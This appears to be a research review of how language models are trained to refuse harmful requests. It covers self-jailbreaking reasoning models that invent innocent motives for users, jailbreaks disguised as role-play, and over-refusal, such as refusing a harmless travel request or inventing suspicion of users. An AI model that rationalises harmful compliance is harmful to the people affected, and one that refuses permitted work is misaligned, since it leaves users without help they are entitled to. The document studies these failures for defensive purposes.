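The behaviour didn't come from imitating excuses in the training data. One of the models, s1.1, trained on only 1,000 reasoning examples, and the researchers found none of the common excuse phrases in them, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

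To test whether the excuses caused the harmful responses, Yong and Bach extracted one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. They took 102 responses where the model had jailbroken itself and stopped the reasoning at the sentence containing the excuse. They then had the model rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone, keeping everything before it the same.

| Next sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
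|---|---|---|
| Original, with the excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten, without it | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The excuses therefore made the model more compliant and weakened its internal signal of harm. When the researchers strengthened that signal just after the excuse, the model refused again. In one example, the model had been about to give instructions for a white supremacist website, but it declined after this change.

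A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. When Yong and Bach repeated the training of s1.1-7B with 50 examples from STAR-1 mixed in, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse, so the training mainly made the model less likely to act on one.

Fifty examples could hardly teach a model what all these harms are, so this is good evidence that it already recognised them. But the researchers started again from the original assistant, which already refused harmful requests, so the examples preserved its refusals during reasoning training rather than restoring refusals it had lost.

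### Labels from before and after the reasoning

Yong and Bach also asked the reasoning models whether each StrongReject prompt was safe or unsafe. The models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time, which supports the idea behind ThinkSafe that safety knowledge survives reasoning training. But every prompt was harmful, so a model that always answered "unsafe" would have scored 100%. The result doesn't show that these models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

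The timing of the question probably matters too. If a developer asks for a label before the model has considered how to answer the credit card request, the model will probably output "harmful". If the developer asks after the model has decided that the user is a security professional, the label may well be "benign", and the training data will then teach the model to comply. Yong and Bach didn't test labels collected this late, but the fall in perceived harmfulness makes the risk plausible. It is safer to collect the label in a separate step before the model plans its answer, but Qihoo 360's template has no such step.

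*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour in reasoning, distinguishes models that write that they should refuse, then override that conclusion, from models that argue the request isn't harmful. A developer can still recover a correct label from the first kind of reasoning, but not from the second, which concludes that the request is harmless.

### AlphaAlign rewards the right decision

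If a model can recognise harm but doesn't act on that knowledge, reinforcement learning may be able to train it to do so. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason about the safety of each prompt and then either answer or give a set refusal. It rewards the decision without showing the model any examples of safety reasoning.

Let $F$ be 1 if the response has the required format and $V$ be 1 if it is a refusal, with both 0 otherwise. The reward is

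$$R=\begin{cases} r_fF+r_aV & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ r_fF-r_aV+H & \text{for a benign prompt,}\end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights. $H$ is a bonus for answers that a separate reward model scores as more helpful than the average of the model's attempts. It is never negative, and refusals don't receive it.

If both weights are 1, refusing a harmful prompt in the correct format earns 2 and answering it earns 1. Refusing a benign prompt earns 0, and answering it earns at least 1. The formula does not score the reasoning, so the reasoning improves only if better reasoning leads to better decisions.

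The prompts come already labeled as harmful or benign, so AlphaAlign rewards agreement with outside labels, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as drawing on the model's own safety awareness. If the locked car question is labeled "harmful", the model gets a higher reward for refusing, even when it correctly reasons that the question is probably innocent.

Training took fewer than 200 steps. An automated attacker that keeps rewriting its requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct 67.69% of the time before training and 4.61% afterwards. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered rose slightly, from 88.92% to 91.29%. Results on other models were more mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered fewer of the harmless prompts, down from 96.31% to 93.14%, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost 8.3 points on school mathematics. The claim that AlphaAlign avoids the usual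 trade-off is therefore too strong.

The most relevant experiment used the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B and left out the helpfulness reward. The model began to recognise harmful requests early in training, and it refused fewer harmless ones as training continued. It ended up safer than Qwen's instruction-tuned version. This supports Lee and colleagues' suggestion that a pretrained model might need reinforcement learning first.

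One label per prompt contains very little information, so the model probably didn't learn from the reward what the various harms are. But AlphaAlign's template included an instruction to evaluate safety and the wording of a refusal. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the refusals that the model produced with this template. If the model had never refused harmful prompts with the template, the safety reward would have had no refusals to strengthen.

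### Carrying refusals into other languages

A model can refuse a request in English but give a harmful answer to the same request in Swahili. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's English behaviour to correct this. The model being trained, called the student, sees a harmful request only in the target language. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, also sees the English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the target language. Training uses reverse KL divergence to move the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

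The method gives more weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Let $y_t^*$ be the teacher's most likely token at position $t$, and let $c_t$ measure the teacher's confidence, from 0 when its 32 most likely tokens are equally probable to 1 when it is certain of one. Before rescaling, the weight is

$$w_t=c_t\,\big(1-p_S(y_t^*)\big),$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability. If $c_t$ is 0.9 and the student gives the token a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.72. If $c_t$ is 0.5 and the student's probability is 0.9, it is only 0.05.

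Qin and colleagues trained on prompts in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested the model in ten languages. Six of these, including Swahili and Javanese, didn't appear in training. The table gives failure rates on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts, after training on text that the student sampled.

| Model | Ten-language average | Bengali | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | 21.21% | 13.97% | 69.52% | 39.37% |
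| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after | 2.03% | 2.22% | 4.13% | 5.08% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 21.68% | 22.22% | 94.92% | 19.68% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 10.04% | 3.81% | 67.62% | 16.83% |

Llama's average on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at about 48%, and its mathematics score rose from 56.04% to 58.11%. Neither test measures over-refusal.

In the most informative control, the teacher received ready-made refusals instead of the English request and reasoning instruction. Llama's failure rate was then 11.55%, and its knowledge score fell sharply to 18.58%. The teacher was more useful when it had to work out the refusal in English. Qwen3-8B also improved with Chinese as the source language, though slightly less than with English. The method therefore needs a language in which the model is already safe, as well as good translations of the prompts.

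Qwen3-8B's Swahili results show that a model can recognise harm without being able to write a good response. The failure rate counts both unsafe and unusable answers. When the researchers trained on the teacher's text instead of the student's, the Swahili failure rate fell to 63.81%, made up of 6.67% unsafe responses and 57.14% unusable ones. The model reasoned safely in English but failed to write a proper answer in Swahili, which more refusal training is unlikely to fix.

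Tests that count only harmful responses hide this problem. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audits 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% either declined because of the language or failed to do the task properly.

### Answering disguised prompts like plain ones

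A model may also refuse a plainly worded request but answer the same request inside a role-play. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat the refusal as the correct answer to both. They record the model's response to the plain prompt, then use SFT to train the model to give that response to the disguised version. The plain wording is the privileged context.

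The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised them, for example by adding a role-play or hiding them in a list of harmless requests. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain version and answered the disguised one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples, depending on the model. Without the filter, the method could train a model to be consistently unsafe.

A second version trains the model to match its activations for the disguised prompt to those for the plain one, over the text both share at the end. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the table compares both versions with SFT on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

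| Training | Harmful responses, ClearHarm | Harmful responses, WildGuardTest | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Own plain-prompt responses | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Matched activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Older model's responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Training on its own responses made Gemini much safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The training data contained only refusals, and Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless prompts to help. The two over-refusal tests have only 86 and 105 prompts, so modest differences between methods mean little.

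A model's own responses may not always be the best source of training data. Training the much smaller Gemma 3 4B on its own responses cut harmful ClearHarm responses from 88.8% to 33.7%. Training it on responses from the previous generation, Gemma 2, cut them to 3.9%, though with more refusals of harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust rather than teaching new behaviour. It can't help with harmful requests that the model answers even when they are plainly worded.

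### Where the knowledge runs out

Safety behaviour also varies by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measures how often open models correctly identify a harm and still give substantial guidance. The rate was 4% for human trafficking, 53% for scientific fraud and 79% for surveillance. Refusal steering might help models act on the harm they recognise in surveillance requests, if the developer can first decide which of those requests the model should refuse.

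Specialist hazards are harder to recognise, and there is much less evidence on them. A request about an unfamiliar chemical may contain no alarming words, so recognising the danger requires knowing what the chemical can be used to make. Steering can only draw on knowledge the model already has. Without it, the model may answer as if the question were ordinary chemistry, or learn to refuse anything that mentions the chemical. General harm tests mostly use requests that sound dangerous, so they probably overstate how well self-distillation would work on specialist hazards.

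New risks cause a similar problem because the relevant facts or rules may not have existed during pretraining. A written policy, as in PolicyAlign, can supply a new rule, but the teacher must still be able to apply it correctly.

Small models can learn to refuse before they can reliably judge which prompts to refuse. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a model with 28 million parameters that explicitly refused 31 of 80 prompts that it shouldn't answer. It refused to explain how to hack an email account but began explaining how to crack software. The smallest models in the ThinkSafe and SGASA experiments, though far larger, did much better with outside instructions than without. Small models may therefore need outside labels or rules even when they can write their own refusals.

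### What a "base model" can prove

The best test of what a model learned in pretraining would use a model with no safety training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tried this with three pretrained models in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024). On average, the models refused 48% of 100 harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Chat training therefore strengthened an existing tendency, at least in these models.

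In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same refusal direction worked before and after chat training. Adding it made the models refuse more often, and removing it from the pretrained models eliminated nearly all refusals. But both models came out after ChatGPT's refusals had spread across the web. Commenters also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text from Gemma 2's training data and that Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, was trained on synthetic text and instruction data. Qwen 1.5 may have been too.

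The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on web data from before ChatGPT's release. It also refused about half the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals. Kissane later tested Pythia 12B, which was trained on an older public dataset, and it refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though in many cases it also claimed incompetence. Pretraining on ordinary text can therefore produce some refusals, perhaps because assistants in that text often decline harmful instructions. These refusals are weaker evidence that a model understands harm than the refusals of newer models.

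Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, found that newer pretrained models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused 48%, Qwen2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B 16%. In each model, the researchers searched for a "refusal circuit", a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own. The circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons. The models refused every harmful request in a new test set when all neurons outside the circuit were switched off, and none when only the circuit was switched off.

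The perfect score isn't good evidence that the circuit recognises harm. The search rewarded the circuit for refusing harmful prompts and included no harmless ones, so a circuit that refuses everything would score equally well. The experiment does show that pretrained models contain the means to refuse.

A pretrained model's refusal rate also depends heavily on how its answer starts. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of responses from the pretrained Olmo-3-7B. On unsafe XSTest prompts, two openings that used the same word and differed only in punctuation and spacing led to harmful responses 42.4% and 0.2% of the time.

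In mathematics, Wang and colleagues traced such effects to the training data. Most of the synthetic reasoning examples Olmo saw late in pretraining begin with that same word. When the researchers replaced it with "chicken" in those examples and repeated the training, starting an answer with "chicken" also made the model reason. They didn't run this experiment for refusals, but Olmo's cautious responses may also come from text that other models wrote.

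Some developers now deliberately include safety training in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant explains why it won't help. A model trained on such data would have no separate post-training, but its refusals would still come from safety examples. The term "base" therefore describes a modern model's stage of development. Unless the developer also publishes the training data, readers can't tell from the term whether the model learned about harm without safety training.

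### Activating knowledge or adding it

One view is that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. AlphaAlign's short training and the 50 examples that protected s1.1 both support this. So does a second experiment by Yu and colleagues, who limited safety training to the neurons in a refusal circuit found beforehand. This led to 44% fewer successful attacks than ordinary SFT and 75% fewer than ordinary DPO, and it also reduced over-refusal. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons worked less well.

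But ordinary safety training changed the original circuit as well as strengthening it. Yu and colleagues extracted a new circuit from Llama-3-8B at each stage of training, starting each search from the previous circuit. At first, consecutive circuits overlapped by 98%, but after 20 stages the overlap had fallen to 78%. Separate searches of the same model found circuits that overlapped by only 26%, so there may be no single mechanism to activate.

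The opposing view is that someone has to add the knowledge at some point. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary pretrained model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions trained with reflections. Knowledge that seems latent during post-training may therefore come from choices about pretraining data. Adding safety data can also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. The paper reports that SafeLM, an earlier model, refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style because it considered the style inappropriate.

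The evidence favours the view that self-distillation activates what the model already knows, at least for familiar harms in languages it handles well. In those cases, it can make refusals more reliable without an external teacher. The evidence is much less convincing that self-distillation can determine which requests the model should refuse. AlphaAlign used the labels on its prompts for this, and López-Ávila and colleagues decided it themselves.

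## Wrong labels and wrong answers

A model that recognises most familiar harms will still mislabel some prompts, and each mistake can add a harmful response or a needless refusal to its training data. The model can also write a wrong response to a prompt it has labelled correctly.

### How often a model mislabels a conversation

Anthropic's *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, telling it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of the conversations that the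 classifier did not flag (the false-positive rate).

Anthropic uses self-assessment to monitor misuse, not to produce training data. The figures also measure agreement with another classifier rather than accuracy, so a harm that both miss isn't counted as an error.

Claude had been trained for this task on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and inherits that model's blind spots, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). At a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest of the four model sizes in the report found about 16% of violations and the largest found 96%. Most starting models in self-distillation experiments are small and have no such training. They also have to label a prompt before there is a response, so their labels are probably less accurate than Fable 5's.

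### The same error rates in two datasets

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and a labeller with the same error rates as Fable 5. The labeller labels 22% of the 5,000 harmful prompts as benign and 1% of the 5,000 benign prompts as harmful. The second column of figures covers the case where the prompts come from ordinary use and only one in a thousand is harmful.

| | Half are harmful | One in a thousand is harmful |
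|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts labelled harmful | 3,900 | about 8 |
| Harmful prompts labelled benign | 1,100 | about 2 |
| Benign prompts labelled harmful | 50 | about 100 |
| Benign prompts labelled benign | 4,950 | about 9,890 |
| Share of "harmful" labels that are right | 98.7% | 7.2% |
| Share of "benign" labels that are wrong | 18.2% | 0.02% |

If $\pi$ is the share of harmful prompts, the share of "harmful" labels that are right is

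$$\frac{0.78\,\pi}{0.78\,\pi+0.01\,(1-\pi)}.$$

In the balanced dataset, the main problem is harmful prompts labeled as benign. In the other dataset, about 93% of the refusals in the training data would be responses to harmless requests. For even half of the refusals to be justified, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.08%.

Most published experiments are closer to the balanced case, because datasets such as SafeChain are built to include harmful prompts. A developer who has a model label real conversations is closer to the unbalanced case. Adding harmful prompts would correct the balance, but the developer would then depend on an outside source for them.

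### What a missed harmful prompt teaches

*Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) gives an idea of how much damage harmful examples can do. To imitate an attack on the safety training of Llama-3-8B, the researchers trained the model on a mix of school mathematics and harmful examples, 1,000 in total. The model's harmfulness score was 2.2 with no harmful examples, 16.2 with 10%, 57.3 with 30% and 71.3 with 50%.

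The 1,100 missed prompts are 11% of the balanced dataset, but they would usually do less damage than that share suggests. A starting model with some safety training refuses many harmful prompts without being instructed to, and a response filter can discard harmful answers. The 3,900 refusals in the same dataset also train the model to refuse. The missed prompts are probably milder than average, since Fable 5 caught nearly all the high-priority conversations.

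### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A model can learn to refuse the wrong prompts even from correctly labelled data. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had two safety-trained Llama models each write 64 responses to each of 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak. For each model, they kept the prompts that drew both safe and harmful responses, about half of the total, and paired each prompt with one of the model's own safe responses. They then trained the model on either the half of these prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses or a random half.

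On WildJailbreak's test prompts, the rate of harmful responses was 11.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 20.1% for the 3-billion-parameter model. Both rates fell to between 1% and 3%. But the models also refused many more harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, such as an innocent request inside a long role-play. Across two test sets, the refusal rate for these prompts rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. For plain harmless prompts, it rose from about 5% to between 32% and 55%.

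Training on plain harmless prompts alone raised refusals of the look-alikes by at most 10 points, so most of the increase came from the harmful prompts. Every role-play in that training data paired a harmful request with a safe response. The model could therefore fit the data by refusing anything that resembled a jailbreak, without working out what the user wanted.

Gupta and colleagues then added an equal number of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, paired with the models' own answers. The table shows the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts.

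| Training prompts | Harmful responses, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | Harmful responses, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
| Hardest half and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

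The look-alikes helped, but both models still refused far more of them than before training. Gupta and colleagues say that harmful responses stayed well below the starting level on all three safety tests, but their figures show that on one of them, WildGuardMix, the 8B model gave harmful responses to 3.2% of prompts before training and to 4.4% after training on the random half with look-alikes.

Three guard models (WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama Guard 3) voted on which responses were harmful, and WildGuard alone identified refusals. The same three chose the safe responses for training and graded the final models. A type of harmful response that two of them regularly miss could therefore enter the training data and go unnoticed in the results.

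*DataRx* (2026) reports the same trade-off. Models trained on mathematics with some safety data mixed in generally became safer but also refused more harmless prompts as the share of safety data rose. The amount of safety data needed depended on the dataset. A few examples from Aegis sharply reduced successful attacks, but adding more sometimes increased them again.

Correcting over-refusal can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrote harmless instructions so that a safety-trained model was more likely to refuse them, then paired the rewritten instructions with the original helpful answers. Training on these pairs made three models refuse substantially less on three safety tests, although the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The models had learned to shift from refusing to complying, and they applied this shift to harmful requests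 too. This happened only when the shift was large and the model couldn't link it to a narrow surface feature of the prompts. The same effect may explain part of the safety that Gupta and colleagues lost when they added look-alikes, though they didn't test this.

### Labels that people dispute

Some prompts and responses have no single correct label. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for the lynching tree, and the model cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that 61 of 104 American raters judged this exchange unsafe, 35 judged it safe and the rest were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. These groups are small, and the conversation was chosen to illustrate disagreement. Still, a majority vote of the whole panel would label the exchange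 unsafe, while a vote of the White raters alone would not.

Sampling a model's label five times and taking the majority doesn't solve this. If all five labels agree, the model is consistent, but people may still be split 61 to 35.

Disagreement can be common across a whole dataset. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, annotators disagreed about whether 143 of 525 responses were harmful, or 27.2%. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for luck:

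$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which two people agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 73% and would agree on 61% by chance, kappa is 0.12/0.39, or 0.31. The average kappa in *DisaBench* was also 0.31, with values ranging from 0.10 to 0.72.

Without this correction, agreement can look better than it is. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) had two people judge 1,050 pairs of prompts and responses. They agreed on 92.57%, mostly because both considered the great majority harmless. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. These figures imply that both marked the same 93 pairs, only 54% of the 171 that at least one of them marked.

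Some safety judgments are less contested. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), annotators rated how harmful responses were and reached an alpha of about 0.80. Alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, which matters less for safety.

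Language and culture also affect the labels. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) found that Korean raters agreed closely about responses to English prompts (alpha above 0.9) but much less about responses to Korean prompts (about 0.5). In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2, the model wrote that a man named Tanaka had never visited Lebanon because he was too busy working as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, but a North African annotator didn't. Official rules can also differ, as the American and Chinese policies did in the Qihoo 360 experiment.

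*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, such as by judging the prompt when they should judge only the response. The policy may be vague, as when a ban on offensive language doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote some. Or annotators may understand the policy but have different values. In each case, a majority vote produces one label without showing why the annotators disagreed. Labels that a model writes for itself also omit the reason for a dispute, because the training data records only what the model decided.

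### A harmful prompt with a harmless response

A prompt label is a poor substitute for a response label. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people judged the whole exchange, and the prompt's original label matched one person's judgment only 61% of the time and the other's only 57%. Most mismatches were safe responses to prompts labelled malicious.

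The prompts that draw harmful responses also vary from model to model. Of 509 such prompts, only 18 drew them from all seven models tested, while 43 drew them from all three of Google's Gemma models and no others. This is a good reason to choose training prompts by the starting model's own failures, as Gupta and colleagues did, because a fixed collection will contain many prompts that a particular model already handles safely.

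### Reasons invented to fit the label

With refusal steering, a wrong prompt label can lead to false reasoning as well as an unnecessary refusal. Suppose the locked car question is labeled "harmful". The instruction then describes the prompt as harmful, so the model has to find some harm in it. It might reason that the user has offered no proof of owning the car and may be planning a theft. Once ThinkSafe removes the instruction, the training example pairs an ordinary question with suspicion that nothing in the question supports.

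The reasoning models in Yong and Bach's paper justified helping by inventing innocent motives for users. The instruction here pushes a model to invent guilty motives instead. A steered model can also see danger where there is none, as SafeSteer's teacher did. It isn't clear how far this reasoning spreads to other prompts, but a model could refuse almost any request on the grounds that the user may be lying.

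A guard model would pass such a refusal, and leaving out the reasoning did its own damage in the ThinkSafe experiments.

### Safe answers that are false or useless

A guard model checks whether a response is dangerous, not whether it is true. If a user asks how long to wait between two medicines, the model might invent a waiting time and add a reminder to consult a doctor. The response would probably pass the guard model's filter, and SFT would then train the model to reproduce the invented waiting time. Dromedary's doubtful polling figures could have passed such a filter too.

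Useless answers are also hard to catch, partly because people disagree about what counts as one. In the Llama 2 study, annotators disagreed in 93 cases about whether the smallest chat model had partly answered a question or failed to answer it. In another 45 cases, they disagreed about whether a refusal was harmful. A filter that sorts responses only into safe and unsafe can't make these distinctions.

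Counting refusals isn't enough to measure safety, because the responses a model does give can be harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset. It still refused many of the test prompts, but its other responses included a threat to kill the user for voting. The original model did not behave this way.

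### Unsafe habits that survive safe training data

Even safe, well-reasoned training responses may not replace the starting model's old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested this with a version of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. Separate reasoning models wrote the training data, so this wasn't self-distillation. Pathmanathan and Huang filtered the data with Llama Guard 3, then trained six ordinary assistants with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on what remained.

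The students learned to reason about safety but still gave some harmful responses. Pathmanathan and Huang therefore sampled eight responses to each harmful test prompt. For many prompts where a single attempt had failed, more than half of the eight responses were safe, so the models could respond safely but did not do so reliably.

The researchers also measured how far each response diverged from the student's probabilities before training. Unsafe responses diverged less than safe ones, and the original and trained models' activations were more alike at the end of an unsafe response. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the original model. That is plausible, but safe responses would diverge more in any case, because the training was meant to add safe behaviour. A similar test on ordinary instruction tuning found little effect, so the problem may be specific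 to models that have recently learned to reason.

They then picked whichever of the eight responses had activations least like the original model's. This lowered the attack success rate by an average of 28% to 35% on three test sets, relative to taking a single response. Choosing the response in which the model was most confident raised the rate by 46% to 87%. Any self-distillation method that selects training responses by the model's own confidence may therefore select the old, unsafe response.

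Self-distillation may be more vulnerable to this problem than the experiment was, because the teacher copy has the same tendencies as the student. A filter has to remove unsafe responses that a safer outside teacher might never have written. Errors the filter misses can also compound if the trained model writes the data for another round of training.

### What it costs to catch the errors

No single check covers all of these errors, and the cheapest ones usually look only for dangerous responses.

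| Error | Check that can catch it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt labelled benign | People read a random sample of the "benign" prompts | Hundreds of readings, which may find nothing if harm is rare |
| Harmless prompt labelled harmful | People read the "harmful" prompts | 3,950 readings in the balanced example, about 108 in the other |
| Refusal of harmless look-alikes | A test on such prompts, followed by training on them if needed | Some loss of safety |
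| Label that depends on a vague rule | Experts rewrite the rule | Weeks of work |
| Label that depends on values | Raters from different groups judge the same items | Many raters per item, and a decision about whose view prevails |
| Invented reason for refusing | A separate judge labels the prompt without seeing the instruction | One short output per prompt, and a person to settle conflicts |
| False or useless answer | A reader checks the facts, and a second judge scores helpfulness | Expert time and another model run per response |
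| Surviving unsafe habit | Several responses to each test prompt | Eight times the computation for eight responses |

Checking a random sample of the prompts labelled benign works much better in the balanced example, where a 5% sample is about 300 prompts, roughly 55 of which would be harmful. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, checking that sample would cost at least $300. When only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a person checking a 5% sample would read almost 500 prompts and have about a one in nine chance of finding any harmful ones. Benign prompts wrongly labelled harmful are easy to correct in that dataset, because a person can read all 108 prompts labelled harmful in a few hours.

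Using a second model as the judge costs less than using people, but its judgments need checking too. In *IndicSafe* (2026), people reviewed 5% of GPT-4o's labels for several South Asian languages. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts, so the judge was least reliable on the ambiguous prompts, where a second opinion was most useful. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes automated judges as unreliable in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In that study, two native speakers per language scored every response against written guidelines, with a further step to settle disagreements.

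Clearer rules can prevent some labelling disputes. In the Llama 2 study, annotators disagreed on about 8% of one model's responses without written guidelines and on about 3% once they had them. Writing the rules can be slow for specialist subjects. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its rules to allow harmless uses. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Clearer rules won't settle disagreements about values, for which Oesterling and colleagues recommend deliberation.

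In Gupta and colleagues' procedure, finding the hard prompts took 320,000 responses per model and 960,000 judgments by guard models. The harmless look-alikes needed only 12,000 responses, four for each of 3,000 prompts, because the researchers were looking for just one answer per prompt that wasn't a refusal. Adding the look-alikes to the training data raised the rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak by 2 to 6 percentage points. Testing and training on look-alikes takes little computation compared with the search for hard prompts, and a developer has little reason to skip it.

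Choosing among eight responses can also make a finished model safer, but the model then has to write eight responses to every request. With the same setting for every model, scores fell by an average of 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge, although Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of general ability as minimal. For many products, that loss would be too large to accept on every request, and the extra computation would be better used to find bad examples before training.

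## Circular supervision: the model as both author and judge

Most ways of catching a wrong label or response need a second opinion. If the model that made the mistake also gives that opinion, it may repeat the mistake. A model that wrongly considers a question about a locked car harmful will probably write a suspicious refusal and then approve it when acting as judge.

Suppose a model gives wrong responses to 100 of 1,000 prompts, and a judge that is right 90% of the time checks all 1,000 responses. The number of wrong responses the judge catches depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the author.

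| | Unrelated mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses that the judge passes | 10 | 100 |
| Good responses that the judge rejects | 90 | 0 |
| Share of all responses that the judge passes | 82% | 100% |

Both judges are 90% accurate, but the second catches nothing. A developer without correct labels sees only the last row, where the second judge looks better. Real judges fall somewhere between these two, and the developer can't tell where from any statistic the process itself produces.

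### Judges that favour their own text

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answer 620 questions that practising doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For an answer by model $j$, the researchers calculated

$$D=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{k\ne j}r_k-r_j,$$

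where $r_j$ is the rank that the author gives its own answer and $r_k$ is the rank from another judge. Rank 1 is best, so a positive $D$ means that the author was more generous than the others. Writing good answers does not raise $D$, because all eight judges rank the same text.

Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places. The published averages imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. The bias was smallest, at 0.32 places, for Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers ranked last overall.

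Hiding who wrote each answer doesn't remove the bias. On the same 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. The bias was also about as large when the judges had no written grading criteria. The judges may be responding to a familiar style, or to their own idea of what a good answer contains. Ansari and colleagues had not finished comparing the rankings with those of doctors, so the experiment doesn't show which judges were right.

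*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures how often a judge wrongly marks a failed requirement as met, using tasks where a program can check the answer. A judge that makes this mistake on 30% of the failed requirements in its own responses and 20% of those in responses by unrelated models has a ratio of 1.5.

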